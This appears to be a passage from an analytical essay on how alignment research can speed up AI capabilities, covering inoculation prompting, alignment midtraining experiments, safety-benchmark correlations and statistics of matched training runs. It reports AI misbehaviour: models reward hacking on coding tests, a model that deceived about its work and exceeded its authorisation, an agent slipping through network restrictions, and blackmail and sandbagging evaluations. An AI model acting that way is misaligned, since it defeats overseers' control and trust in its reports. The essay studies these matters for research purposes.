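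Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. If the company learns its own cost p before bidding, its best bid becomes 1 + p/2, and the expected profit rises to 28/96. If it learns the rivals' lowest bid instead, it can bid just below that or stay out, and the expected profit rises to 54/96. Knowing the rivals' bid is therefore worth 27/96 to the company, compared with 1/96 for knowing its own cost, even though the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide.

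This example also shows why the estimate of uplift needs both q and g. The company almost always changes its bid after learning its own cost, but the new bid is only slightly better. Similarly, a paper can lead a laboratory to change its training (a high q) but have hardly any effect on capability (a low g).

Howard also found that knowing both quantities is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Two findings can therefore be worth more together than separately, which will matter when a model has more than one fault.

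All these figures are for a company that cares only about average profit. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that for people who care about risk, analysts have measured the value of information as either the expected gain in utility or the most that someone should pay for the information. A developer worried about a rare disaster in training may pay a lot for a result that barely changes the average outcome.

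### Keeping or discarding flawed environments

A developer might have a batch of coding environments (tasks where the model writes a program and a script scores it) in which the model can cheat. The developer can discard them, or keep them and add an inoculation prompt. We can measure each outcome in days of capability progress, counting discarding as zero. If inoculation works at the developer's scale, the extra practice gains 10 days. If it fails, the model learns to cheat in general and the staff lose 30 days undoing the damage. These numbers are invented. If w is the probability that inoculation works, keeping the environments is better than discarding them when 10w is greater than 30(1 − w), which means when w is above 75%.

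The developer starts with a 60% probability that the environments are safe to keep, which is too low for it to keep them, so it discards them. Knowing for certain whether they are safe would gain it 6 days on average, because there is a 60% chance it would learn that it could keep them and gain 10 days.

A paper is less reliable than a clairvoyant. Suppose experiments on small models give a favourable result 90% of the time if the method works at the developer's scale, and 50% of the time if it doesn't. A favourable paper then raises w from 60% to 73%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 23%. The developer discards the environments in both cases, so the paper has no value for this decision, even though it changes w a good deal. A test on something close to the developer's real training process would be more useful. In the table, such a test gives a favourable result 90% of the time if the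 method works and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

| Source of evidence | w after a favourable result | Choice after a favourable result | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Discard | 0 days |
| Small-model paper | 73% | Discard | 0 days |
| Production-like test | 93% | Keep | 4.2 days |
| Clairvoyant | 100% | Keep | 6 days |

However, the paper may persuade the developer to run the better test itself. If the errors in the test and the paper are unrelated, the test is worth 4.2 days to the developer before it reads the favourable paper, at 60%, and 5.8 days afterwards, at 73%. If running the test takes the equivalent of five days, the developer will run it only after reading the paper. There is then a 68% chance that the test comes out well and the developer keeps the environments. So q is zero if the developer must decide on the paper alone, and 0.68 if it can check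 the result first. Large laboratories can run such checks, so an estimate of q should account for whether a finding is promising enough to test, as well as whether it is convincing enough to adopt.

An outsider doesn't know a laboratory's payoffs. If the developer lost 20 days to a failure instead of 30, it would need only 67% confidence, and the small-model paper would be enough. The outsider's q has to reflect uncertainty about both the payoffs and how the laboratory will read the evidence.

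The calculation also assumes that the developer already knew inoculation prompting was an option. If nobody there had thought of it, publication adds an option, which can be worth much more than a better estimate of how well a familiar one works. This is plausible for inoculation prompting, since few people would think of asking a model to cheat in order to prevent cheating.

A training change counts towards q even if it doesn't improve capabilities. For example, a developer might adopt a technique purely because it makes the model more honest, and this would count even if g is zero.

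### How a disposition finding can add capability

The example above relies on one way a disposition finding can make a model more capable, which is by letting the developer use data it used to avoid. With inoculation prompting, Wichers and colleagues got better code from a model trained entirely on solutions that cheat, so a developer might reasonably hope to learn something from environments it would otherwise throw away. The gain is smaller if the developer could have repaired those environments by writing better tests, because inoculation then saves only the work of repairing them.

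This is an inference from small experiments. Anthropic's reported use of inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings is evidence that it adopted the method, but a company can adopt it purely as a precaution. To confirm that the method improves capabilities this way, we would need the company to state, in a system card (the report a developer issues with a model) or similar document, that it kept data it would otherwise have discarded and that the model improved as a result.

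A finding can also make a corrective step unnecessary. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied whether models behave worse because they were trained on so much text about badly behaved AI. One remedy is to filter such text out of the training data, and their filter flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main data set. Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked better and needed no filtering. This would save some work for a developer that had planned to filter, but for one that had not, adding the documents would be extra work.

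Sometimes a model is capable enough to sell but behaves too badly for its developer to release. A finding that corrects the behaviour then makes an existing capability available to users. This route can have the largest visible effect of any, and the last part of this section discusses a recent case.

Publication can also redirect research without changing any model that a company sells. Soon after Tice and colleagues released their results, OpenAI repeated part of the work on a larger scale. That is a clear effect of publication, but a research experiment counts as a training decision here only if it changes how the company produces its models. Redirected research could also slow capabilities slightly, since staff who are testing alignment methods have less time for capabilities work.

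### Training on stories about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), then on another 50 billion in midtraining, a shorter stage with better data that comes before the model is trained to act as an assistant. Only the training data about AI differed between models. One model had ordinary data and another had filtered data. Two more had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the total data.

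To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each describes a situation and offers one aligned action and one misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

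| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted through assistant training. When the researchers also gave the models a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with aligned documents did so 9% of the time. Adding the documents late worked nearly as well as including them from the start. Without the system prompt, the rate was 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout and 15.2% for one trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

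On seven capability benchmarks, the models trained with aligned documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average than the model trained with ordinary data. The researchers did not repeat the training runs, so some of this difference may be chance variation. Still, the results show no capability gain that would give a developer a commercial reason to adopt the method.

A frontier laboratory would have other doubts. The questions are short and offer only two answers, and the model takes no actions. Assistant training consisted of imitating good responses and learning from pairs of better and worse ones, without the reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that gives current models much of their reasoning ability. Tice and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and found that their method did not prevent emergent misalignment. A developer reading the paper would learn that the documents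 can change a small model's answers, but not whether the change would remain after the developer's own training process.

### OpenAI's test

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addressed this question. Alignment midtraining means training on documents about well-behaved AI systems between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI from Tice and colleagues (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. The third skipped this stage.

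All three then received the same reasoning training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks. The researchers left out safety training so it would not obscure the effect of the documents. The finished models scored about as well as expected for their size on GPQA Diamond, which tests difficult science questions, and on CodeForces, which tests competitive programming. The three did not differ significantly in general capability.

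On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on aligned documents came first, the one with no extra documents second and the one trained on misaligned documents last, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are a little less similar to the training documents.

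OpenAI's researchers then ran seven chat evaluations, including tests of compliance with the company's published rules for its models, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use, and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The aligned documents led to better behaviour in the blackmail test, while the misaligned documents led to better behaviour in a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both models did at least as well on all seven as the model with no extra documents.

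That last result is odd if the model is learning to imitate the AI characters in the documents. The researchers suggest that reading about alignment may make the subject more salient, whichever way the characters behave. Their comparison can't test this, because the third model received no extra documents. A version trained on the same amount of unrelated text would show whether the subject matters.

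The models also performed tasks in which they could take actions. Some tested whether a model would secretly break rules or underperform on purpose, and others were coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The aligned documents produced the best score on some of these tests and the worst on another. The three models' average scores across all the tests did not differ significantly.

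This result gives a developer a strong reason not to add the documents. The developer wants the finished model to behave well, particularly when it acts by itself, and that is where the effect disappeared. The developer would have to prepare the documents, check for side effects and maintain another training stage, and could expect little improvement on the tests closest to actual use. The documents did have some benefit in chat, but misaligned documents did about as well, so the chat results give no particular support to the theory behind the method. The uplift estimate is low both because q is small and because the capability scores show no sign of a positive g.

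The test doesn't reduce q to zero. A production model also goes through safety training, which might preserve or strengthen the effect of the documents. OpenAI's researchers tried one set of documents at one point in training, and they say 340 million tokens may have been too few. They remain enthusiastic about the general approach and suggest other material, such as demonstrations of good behaviour or explanations of the rules a model should follow. A laboratory with a better set of documents could reasonably run its own test. But the case for adoption now depends on that test, and the original publication contributes mainly the idea.

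The OpenAI researchers chose midtraining partly because they think developers are more likely to adopt changes there than in pretraining. Pretraining is usually the most expensive stage, and a mistake there affects everything that follows. A developer can test a midtraining change before committing much to it by training copies of an existing pretrained model with and without the change and comparing them, as OpenAI did here. If the change does harm, the original model is still available. Tice and colleagues make the same point about their late-stage results, where a team can revise its documents without retraining from the beginning. So if two findings have equal evidence, the one that applies later in training should get a higher q.

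### Doubts about inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is easier to try than alignment midtraining and has more evidence supporting it. But later work has raised doubts that bear directly on whether to keep or discard flawed environments.

In the replication study described earlier, fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. This matters more for q than a general doubt about the theory would, because the developer kept the flawed environments so that the model could learn something useful from them. If what it learns doesn't carry over to ordinary prompts, the developer has taken a risk for nothing. In one of the study's set-ups, the suppression caused by irrelevant prompts grew with the size of the training set, although another showed no clear trend. Production training uses far more data than any of these experiments, so the developer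 can't assume the loss will stay small.

More realistic cheating has also proved harder to inoculate against. One researcher who helped develop the technique fine-tuned models on code that looked like an honest attempt but returned the expected test answers if that attempt failed. A short prompt asking the model to reward hack made little difference to the resulting misaligned behaviour. A variant of the long prompt used to generate the cheating data did work, and it included a worked example. A developer that can describe the cheats in such detail may be able to fix the tests instead, and would then have much less reason to use inoculation.

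These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they may not apply to reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that inoculation could stop reward hacking in reinforcement learning from leading to broader misalignment, which is closer to the problem developers face. A laboratory that trusts this evidence should discount the fine-tuning results somewhat, though preventing broader misalignment is different from preserving useful coding lessons.

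Suppose the original papers had made a developer 80% confident that inoculation would work in its environments, so it planned to keep them. If the later findings are twice as likely when the method fails as when it works, the odds that it works fall from four to one to two to one, and the developer's confidence falls to 67%. This is below the earlier threshold of 75%, so the developer drops its plan. If other developers' thresholds are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, the proportion willing to keep the environments falls from 75% to about 42%, which reduces q by nearly half.

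Published doubts about the method matter less to laboratories that can easily test it themselves. A laboratory that already runs many small training experiments could compare several inoculation prompts, and it will probably give its own result more weight than anything in the literature. The doubts may even help such a laboratory by giving it reasons to try rephrased prompts and check whether the wanted skill survives. They should lower q most for developers who would have to adopt or reject the method on published evidence alone.

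### When behaviour holds back a release

The evidence so far suggests that q is often low, and that the capability gain may be small even when a developer adopts the finding. The best recent reason to doubt this as a general rule is OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but cancelled at the end of September because of how it behaved in internal tests.

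Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model had improved on "laziness" but did not quite meet the standard for staying within its authorisation and communicating what it had done. These are faults of disposition in a model that Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes as more capable on complex tasks.

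A method that made the model honest about its work and kept it within its instructions, without making it lazy again, could therefore have changed a major release decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI would look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. A company doing this would have strong reason to try a relevant finding at once, so q might be close to 1.

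But the finding would have to fix one fault without bringing back another, which a method that simply made the model stop more often would not do. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain as saying that there is a trade-off in anything regarding safety and alignment. According to Digital Trends, she also told the Wall Street Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If OpenAI would have refused to release the model with either fault, fixing only one would not have changed the decision. The two fixes would have had great value together but none separately, which is a more extreme version of Howard's result about joint information.

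OpenAI's next release limits how much time a fix could have saved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. If a published method had rescued GPT-6.1 in time for its planned October release, users would have had a new model two to seven weeks sooner. This estimate is optimistic because OpenAI would have needed time to apply the method and repeat its tests.

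It isn't clear that OpenAI fixed the behaviour completely. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi's newsletter post about the new model's system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed similarly to the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 and not the cancelled GPT-6.1, it doesn't show how much OpenAI had improved the behaviour since September. But OpenAI was willing to release a model whose reporting was worse in one respect than that of the model already on sale. It evidently didn't require a complete fix before release, and an outsider who assumed that it did would overestimate how much OpenAI needed outside help.

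### Earlier release and a more capable model

GPT-6.1 Astra already existed when OpenAI cancelled its release. A method that corrected the model's behaviour would have brought it to users sooner, but its ability to write software or solve scientific problems would have been much the same. The marginal capability uplift measures capability progress, so it shouldn't directly include the weeks saved on a release.

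An earlier release can still speed up later progress, because it brings in revenue, shows the company where the model fails, and gives outside researchers a better tool. If GPT-6.1 had come out five weeks earlier, and having it on the market had made OpenAI's own research 1% faster during those weeks, the uplift would have been a twentieth of a week, or about eight hours. Reporting the uplift as five weeks would have overstated it a hundredfold.

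People may still worry about the earlier release. If the danger is misuse by customers, the important date is when they get access. If the danger is that a competitor will feel pressure to hurry, a public release matters more than an unpublished result inside a company. An estimate for these purposes should report the change in release date separately from the change in capability.

Bad dispositions affect capability progress more directly when they interfere with work inside the laboratory. An agent that ignores limits is a poor research assistant, however skilled it is, because its developer can't safely leave it alone with valuable systems. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, Digital Trends reported. A finding that made agents reliably respect such limits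 might have prevented or shortened the pause, and all the time saved would count as capability progress.

But OpenAI had another way to restart. Bloomberg reported that it resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, a containment measure that doesn't require a model with better dispositions. The value of a disposition finding to OpenAI would then have been the time and convenience it saved compared with containment, which is much less than the whole pause. If containment becomes harder or more expensive as models improve, findings that make models trustworthy will be worth more to developers, and both q and g will rise.

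## How large the capability effect is

The capability effect, g, is the proportional gain in a laboratory's rate of capability progress once it acts on a finding. Nobody observes g directly, so claims about it usually rest on the researchers' own judgement, on correlations between benchmark scores, or on experiments that train models with and without the finding. The experiments give by far the best evidence, but even a careful one measures only a change in test scores, and converting that into g requires further assumptions.

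### The researchers' own judgement

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed a questionnaire for safety researchers to fill in about their own papers. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, and the first half of the sheet asks how the work reduces such risks. The second half contains six questions about the balance between safety and capabilities. Two of these call for written answers:

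- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- In what way might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks?

The other four are boxes to tick:

- Does the work advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Does it help with any of a long list of general goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency and helpfulness?
- In humans, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
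- Does the safety benefit come along with other advances in capability, or as a result of them?

Researchers could tick the general-goals box for almost any disposition finding, because the list includes "executing clear instructions" as well as helpfulness. A method that makes a model slightly more willing to admit mistakes would get the same tick as one that doubles the useful work it does. Hendrycks and Mazeika say no single answer is decisive. They also recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on standard capability tests, so they didn't intend the sheet to replace experiments.

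The answers on two completed sheets are of little help in estimating g. One concerns representation engineering, a set of techniques for reading a language model's internal states and adjusting them, for example to make the model more honest. Its developers deny that it broadly improves general capabilities, because it leaves the underlying model fixed and only nudges its behaviour. But nudging a fixed model can help it complete more tasks, much as a better prompt does for a base model. The developers also applied their reading technique to ordinary question-answering tests, so a gain in usable capability is plausible.

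Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, were much more forthcoming. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, when the raters know more about some parts of a task than about others. They wrote in their sheet, "We hope to increase the capabilities of RLHF". They argue that this would help AI systems keep up on tasks where success is hard to specify, such as alignment research. They also acknowledge that better RLHF might hasten dangerous systems, and they are unsure about the net effect.

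The experiments in *The Expertise Problem* suggest that its direct effect on capabilities was close to zero, although someone who read only the two sheets would give it the higher g. Daniels-Koch and Freedman used simulated raters and two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. Their best results came from always asking the rater who knew most about the question, which they note isn't feasible with real people, whose expertise isn't visible to the algorithm. The developers of representation engineering worked with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are much closer to the models that AI laboratories train. The sheets differ mainly in how the researchers expect their work to reduce risk, and perhaps in how candid the researchers are.

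Researchers also have reasons to play down spillover. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) points out that grant applicants may describe what is mainly capabilities work as safety research. Researchers who admit to a large spillover may lose support, and they risk little by denying it because hardly anyone will run the experiment that could prove them wrong. Wanting their methods to look useful puts some pressure on them in the other direction, so the same paper can advertise better performance in its abstract and deny any capability gain in its appendix.

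The sheet has no question about what would have happened without the paper, so nobody filling it in has to consider whether laboratories already have the result or what they would use in its place. Hendrycks and Mazeika call one item a "counterfactual impact question", but it concerns whether any practical system could ever markedly outperform humans at the task. Its purpose is to find out whether a future human-level AI would make the safety work obsolete.

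Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a popular software library so that it generated text from GPT-2 faster. In the example sheet for Jiminy Cricket, they concede that this contributes to capabilities research, but add that other tools already gave similar speedups, so "the marginal impact was low". Comparing the modified library with existing tools is right for g, which measures the gain over whatever the laboratory would otherwise have done.

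A sheet can also indicate the direction of the effect. In another example, Hendrycks and Mazeika assess adversarial training, which makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on deliberately corrupted images. They report that it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and considerably increases the cost of training, so g would be negative for a developer who adopted it. An author who knows the work well can often identify such effects. Uses that appear years later are much harder to foresee, especially in interpretability research, which studies how models work internally.

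### Correlation across models

Hendrycks and Mazeika also worked with Ren on *Safetywashing*, which relies on measurement rather than the judgement used in the questionnaire. Safetywashing means presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues tried to identify the safety benchmarks that make this easy because models score better on them simply by becoming more capable.

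They began with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of columns along which the models differed most. Each model's capability score is its value on that combination:

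capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Here B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 models trained as assistants and 78.3% among 27 base models. Among the assistants, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by safety score, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). They reversed the scores on some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The table gives some results for the assistants.

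| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm and seeks less power in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

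The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability benchmark did. GPQA is in the table because researchers had used it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

These figures cover models available by 2024, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change. The sycophancy correlation is an obvious one to recheck, because developers could reverse its sign by training their largest models heavily against flattery, without changing what those models can do.

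A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities means that more capable models tend to get higher safety scores. It is sometimes taken as evidence that work on the benchmark speeds up capabilities, but spillover depends on whether applying a safety finding makes a given model more capable. The models in the sample differed in size, training data, methods and developer all at once. Larger training runs raise most scores together, so two benchmarks can be closely correlated even if a method that improves one does nothing for the other.

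Calibration is a good example. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. One measure of this, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, it works out as

(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

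The first term is calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time but always claims 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. If its developer teaches it to claim 60%, the score improves to 0.24, but the model answers the same number of questions correctly. Yet across the language models in *Safetywashing*, Brier score performance had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A paper on calibration could therefore report a large improvement on one of the safety metrics most correlated with capabilities and still have a g of zero.

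The negative correlation for sycophancy doesn't mean that removing sycophancy would make a model less capable. A model that stops agreeing with its user's errors might well complete more tasks. The correlation also can't be used to estimate the size of any gain, because Spearman's method uses only the models' rank order and ignores the distances between their scores.

The method is still useful for deciding what to check. If a paper's main evidence is a higher TruthfulQA score, the researchers may have made the model more accurate in general, so we should look for gains on ordinary tests. Ren and colleagues found that plausible verbal arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability, which is a reason to distrust confident answers on a questionnaire.

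### Matched training runs

A developer can measure a finding's effect on capability by training two models, one that applies the finding and one that doesn't. Both should start from the same partly trained model and use the same settings and data, except where the finding changes them. The developer should also spend as much time tuning the old method as the new one.

The right control for g is the model the laboratory would otherwise have trained. The natural control for testing whether inoculation prompting works is a model trained on the same cheating examples without the added sentence. But a developer who would otherwise discard the flawed environments needs a control trained without them, and one who would otherwise repair them needs a control trained on the repaired versions. The gain will probably be largest against the model trained on the cheating examples without the added sentence,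 because that model learns to cheat.

Both models should also get the same amount of compute. If a method adds a billion tokens of new documents, the control should train on a billion extra tokens of the developer's usual data. Otherwise the new model may look better because it trained for longer. Compute should also be equal when the models answer questions. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training, and found that some needed no extra compute to run while others used about a hundred times as much per answer. A method that makes a model more persistent may raise its score by making it work longer. This could be a real benefit, but a fair test would let the control use the same amount of compute, perhaps by making several attempts.

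Comparing a single pair of training runs can be misleading, because the result depends partly on the random seed, a number that fixes choices such as the order of the examples. Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained each version of their system five times. On the walking task, choosing the most expert rater raised the average reward from 259 to 890, with standard deviations of 186 and 95 between runs. The difference of 631 has a standard error of about 93, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. On the pole-balancing task, the average rose from 396 to 756, but the standard deviations were 338 and 334. The difference of 360 has a standard error of about 213, and its 95% interval includes zero. If they had trained each version only once, the version with the lower average could quite easily have scored higher.

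The developer also needs a suitable range of tasks. Davidson and colleagues recommend choosing the benchmarks before the experiment, because researchers are tempted to report the ones on which their method looks best. A broad knowledge test alone would miss most of what matters for a disposition finding, so the set should include long tasks that a model might abandon, coding problems on which it might cheat (with cheating counted as failure), and instructions with many conditions. It should also include ordinary mathematics and science, where the method might lower performance.

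Model size makes the effect harder to estimate, because an improvement can grow or shrink as models get larger. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, which asks a model to reason in steps before answering, usually helps larger models more. An outside researcher who can afford matched runs only on small models can test several sizes and look for a trend, but extending that trend to a frontier model is still a guess. A laboratory can test models much closer to its product, though it probably can't repeat its most expensive training run several times.

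### How precise the comparison is

GPQA Diamond, one of the tests in OpenAI's midtraining experiment, has 198 questions. If a model answers 60% of them correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 198) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. For the difference between two independent runs, the standard error is √2 times as large, about 4.9 points, and the 95% interval is about ±9.7 points. So if one model scores 60% and the other 63%, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 13.

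This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different sets of questions. In a matched experiment they answer the same ones, and a question that is easy or hard for both tells us nothing about the difference between them. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. If b is the proportion that only the new model gets right, and c the proportion that only the control gets right, the standard error of the difference is

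√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n),

where n is the number of questions. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of the questions and each wins half of those. The interval narrows to ±6.2 points, with no extra testing.

Asking each question several times narrows the interval further. Suppose both models always solve 40% of the questions, solve another 40% half the time, and never solve the remaining 20%. Each averages 60%, and on a single attempt they will disagree on about 20% of the questions, as before. All of that disagreement comes from chance on the questions they solve half the time. With ten attempts per question, most of this chance variation averages out and the interval falls to ±2.0 points.

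However, repeated attempts don't reduce the variation caused by chance in training. Suppose scores from repeated runs of the same training recipe have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a figure invented for illustration. The last column of the table adds this variation to the uncertainty from the test itself.

| Comparison on 198 questions | Interval from the test alone | Interval with training variation |
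|---|---|---|
| One run each, questions not paired | ±9.7 | ±10.5 |
| One run each, paired, one attempt | ±6.2 | ±7.5 |
| One run each, paired, ten attempts | ±2.0 | ±4.6 |
| Five runs each, paired, ten attempts | ±0.9 | ±2.1 |

By the third row, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from training, so further attempts at the questions would waste money. These intervals also assume that the finding changes the model's chance of answering correctly by a similar amount on every question. If it helps on some questions and hurts on others, the result depends partly on which 198 questions are in the test, and the developer needs more questions to average this out.

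With intervals this wide, "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a finding has no effect. If a finding raised the score by 5 points, a comparison with one run each and unpaired questions would detect it only about one time in six. OpenAI's midtraining experiment showed no significant capability difference, which rules out a very large effect but not a modest gain or loss.

To show that an effect is small, researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then check that the whole interval falls short of it. If they choose 3 points and the most careful design in the table gives a gain of 0.5 points, the interval runs from −1.6 to 2.6, so they can reasonably say that any effect is below their threshold. With one run each and one attempt per question, the interval around the same gain would run from −7.0 to 8.0, which is too wide to rule out a gain or loss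 of more than 3 points.

Testing on many benchmarks can make a finding appear to have an effect when it has none. If a finding has no effect and researchers try it on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. Choosing the main measure beforehand, or averaging across all the tests, prevents a chance result from being reported as the main one.

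### Compute-equivalent gain

A 5-point gain on one test may be much harder to achieve than on another. To make such gains comparable, Davidson and colleagues convert them into training compute. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the new technique. They then estimate C′, the compute that would have produced the better performance without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so a value of 5 means the technique improved the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

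Davidson and colleagues base their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting on PaLM, a family of language models from Google. On two sets of math word problems, the prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times the compute, and the compute-equivalent gain is about 9. This is probably too high. The larger model was trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with a different set of models. The prompting also increased the compute needed to produce an answer by up to ten times.

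When no larger model matches the improved score, the estimate comes from how quickly scores rise with compute. In one case, a technique for checking mathematical solutions raised a model's score by 8 points. Without the technique, a model with about 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher than the original model. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the compute-equivalent gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

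The result depends heavily on the test, as it did for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 3,900 when people judged which responses they preferred, above 130 on three language benchmarks, and little or none on many others. They consider the first figure too optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model to satisfy exactly those preferences. A huge gain can also mean that extra compute hardly helps on that test. A base model many times larger may still answer a question with more questions, so no realistic amount of pretraining would match a little instruction training.

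Converting a score into compute also magnifies its uncertainty. The careful experiment found a gain of half a point, with an interval from −1.6 to 2.6. If 20 points are worth a factor of 200 in compute, as in the mathematics example, the best estimate is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.14, with an interval from about 0.65 to 2.0. The finding could therefore be equivalent to anything from losing a third of the training compute to doubling it.

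### From compute to g

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much better a model is, whereas g measures how much faster the laboratory improves. Having a technique early can speed up a laboratory's work by saving compute or giving its staff a better model for their research.

The numbers in this rough calculation of the saved compute are invented. With a compute-equivalent gain of 1.14, the laboratory could train an equally good model with about 12% less compute. If such training takes a fifth of all its compute, the saving is 2.5% of the total. If each extra 1% of compute speeds up its research by 0.4%, g is about 1%. Under the same assumptions, the interval from 0.65 to 2.0 gives a g between roughly −4% and 4%, so five matched runs on each side and ten attempts at every question would not have established whether the finding speeds up capabilities or slows them down. More tests and more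 training runs would narrow the range.

The calculation assumes that the gain applies to everything the laboratory wants from the model, but a gain on one benchmark usually doesn't. If a finding is worth a factor of 1.14 on a tenth of the laboratory's tasks and nothing on the rest, the average gain in compute is only about 1.3%, and g falls to about 0.1%. Weighting the tasks requires knowing something about what the laboratory is trying to improve. For a company that mainly sells coding agents, a gain on long programming tasks should count for far more than it would in an average over academic tests.

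The effect also depends on the laboratory's other techniques. Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques for the same task have diminishing returns, so that two with gains of 5 would together give a gain of much less than 25. A published experiment usually adds the finding to a fairly simple training process, but a frontier laboratory already has many remedies for cheating and inattention, and some of them may solve the same problem. Adopting the finding also takes compute and staff time. The techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed typically needed less than 1% of the original training compute, but their estimates left out staff time. If a finding saves a little compute but occupies several good engineers for a month, g could easily be negative for that month.

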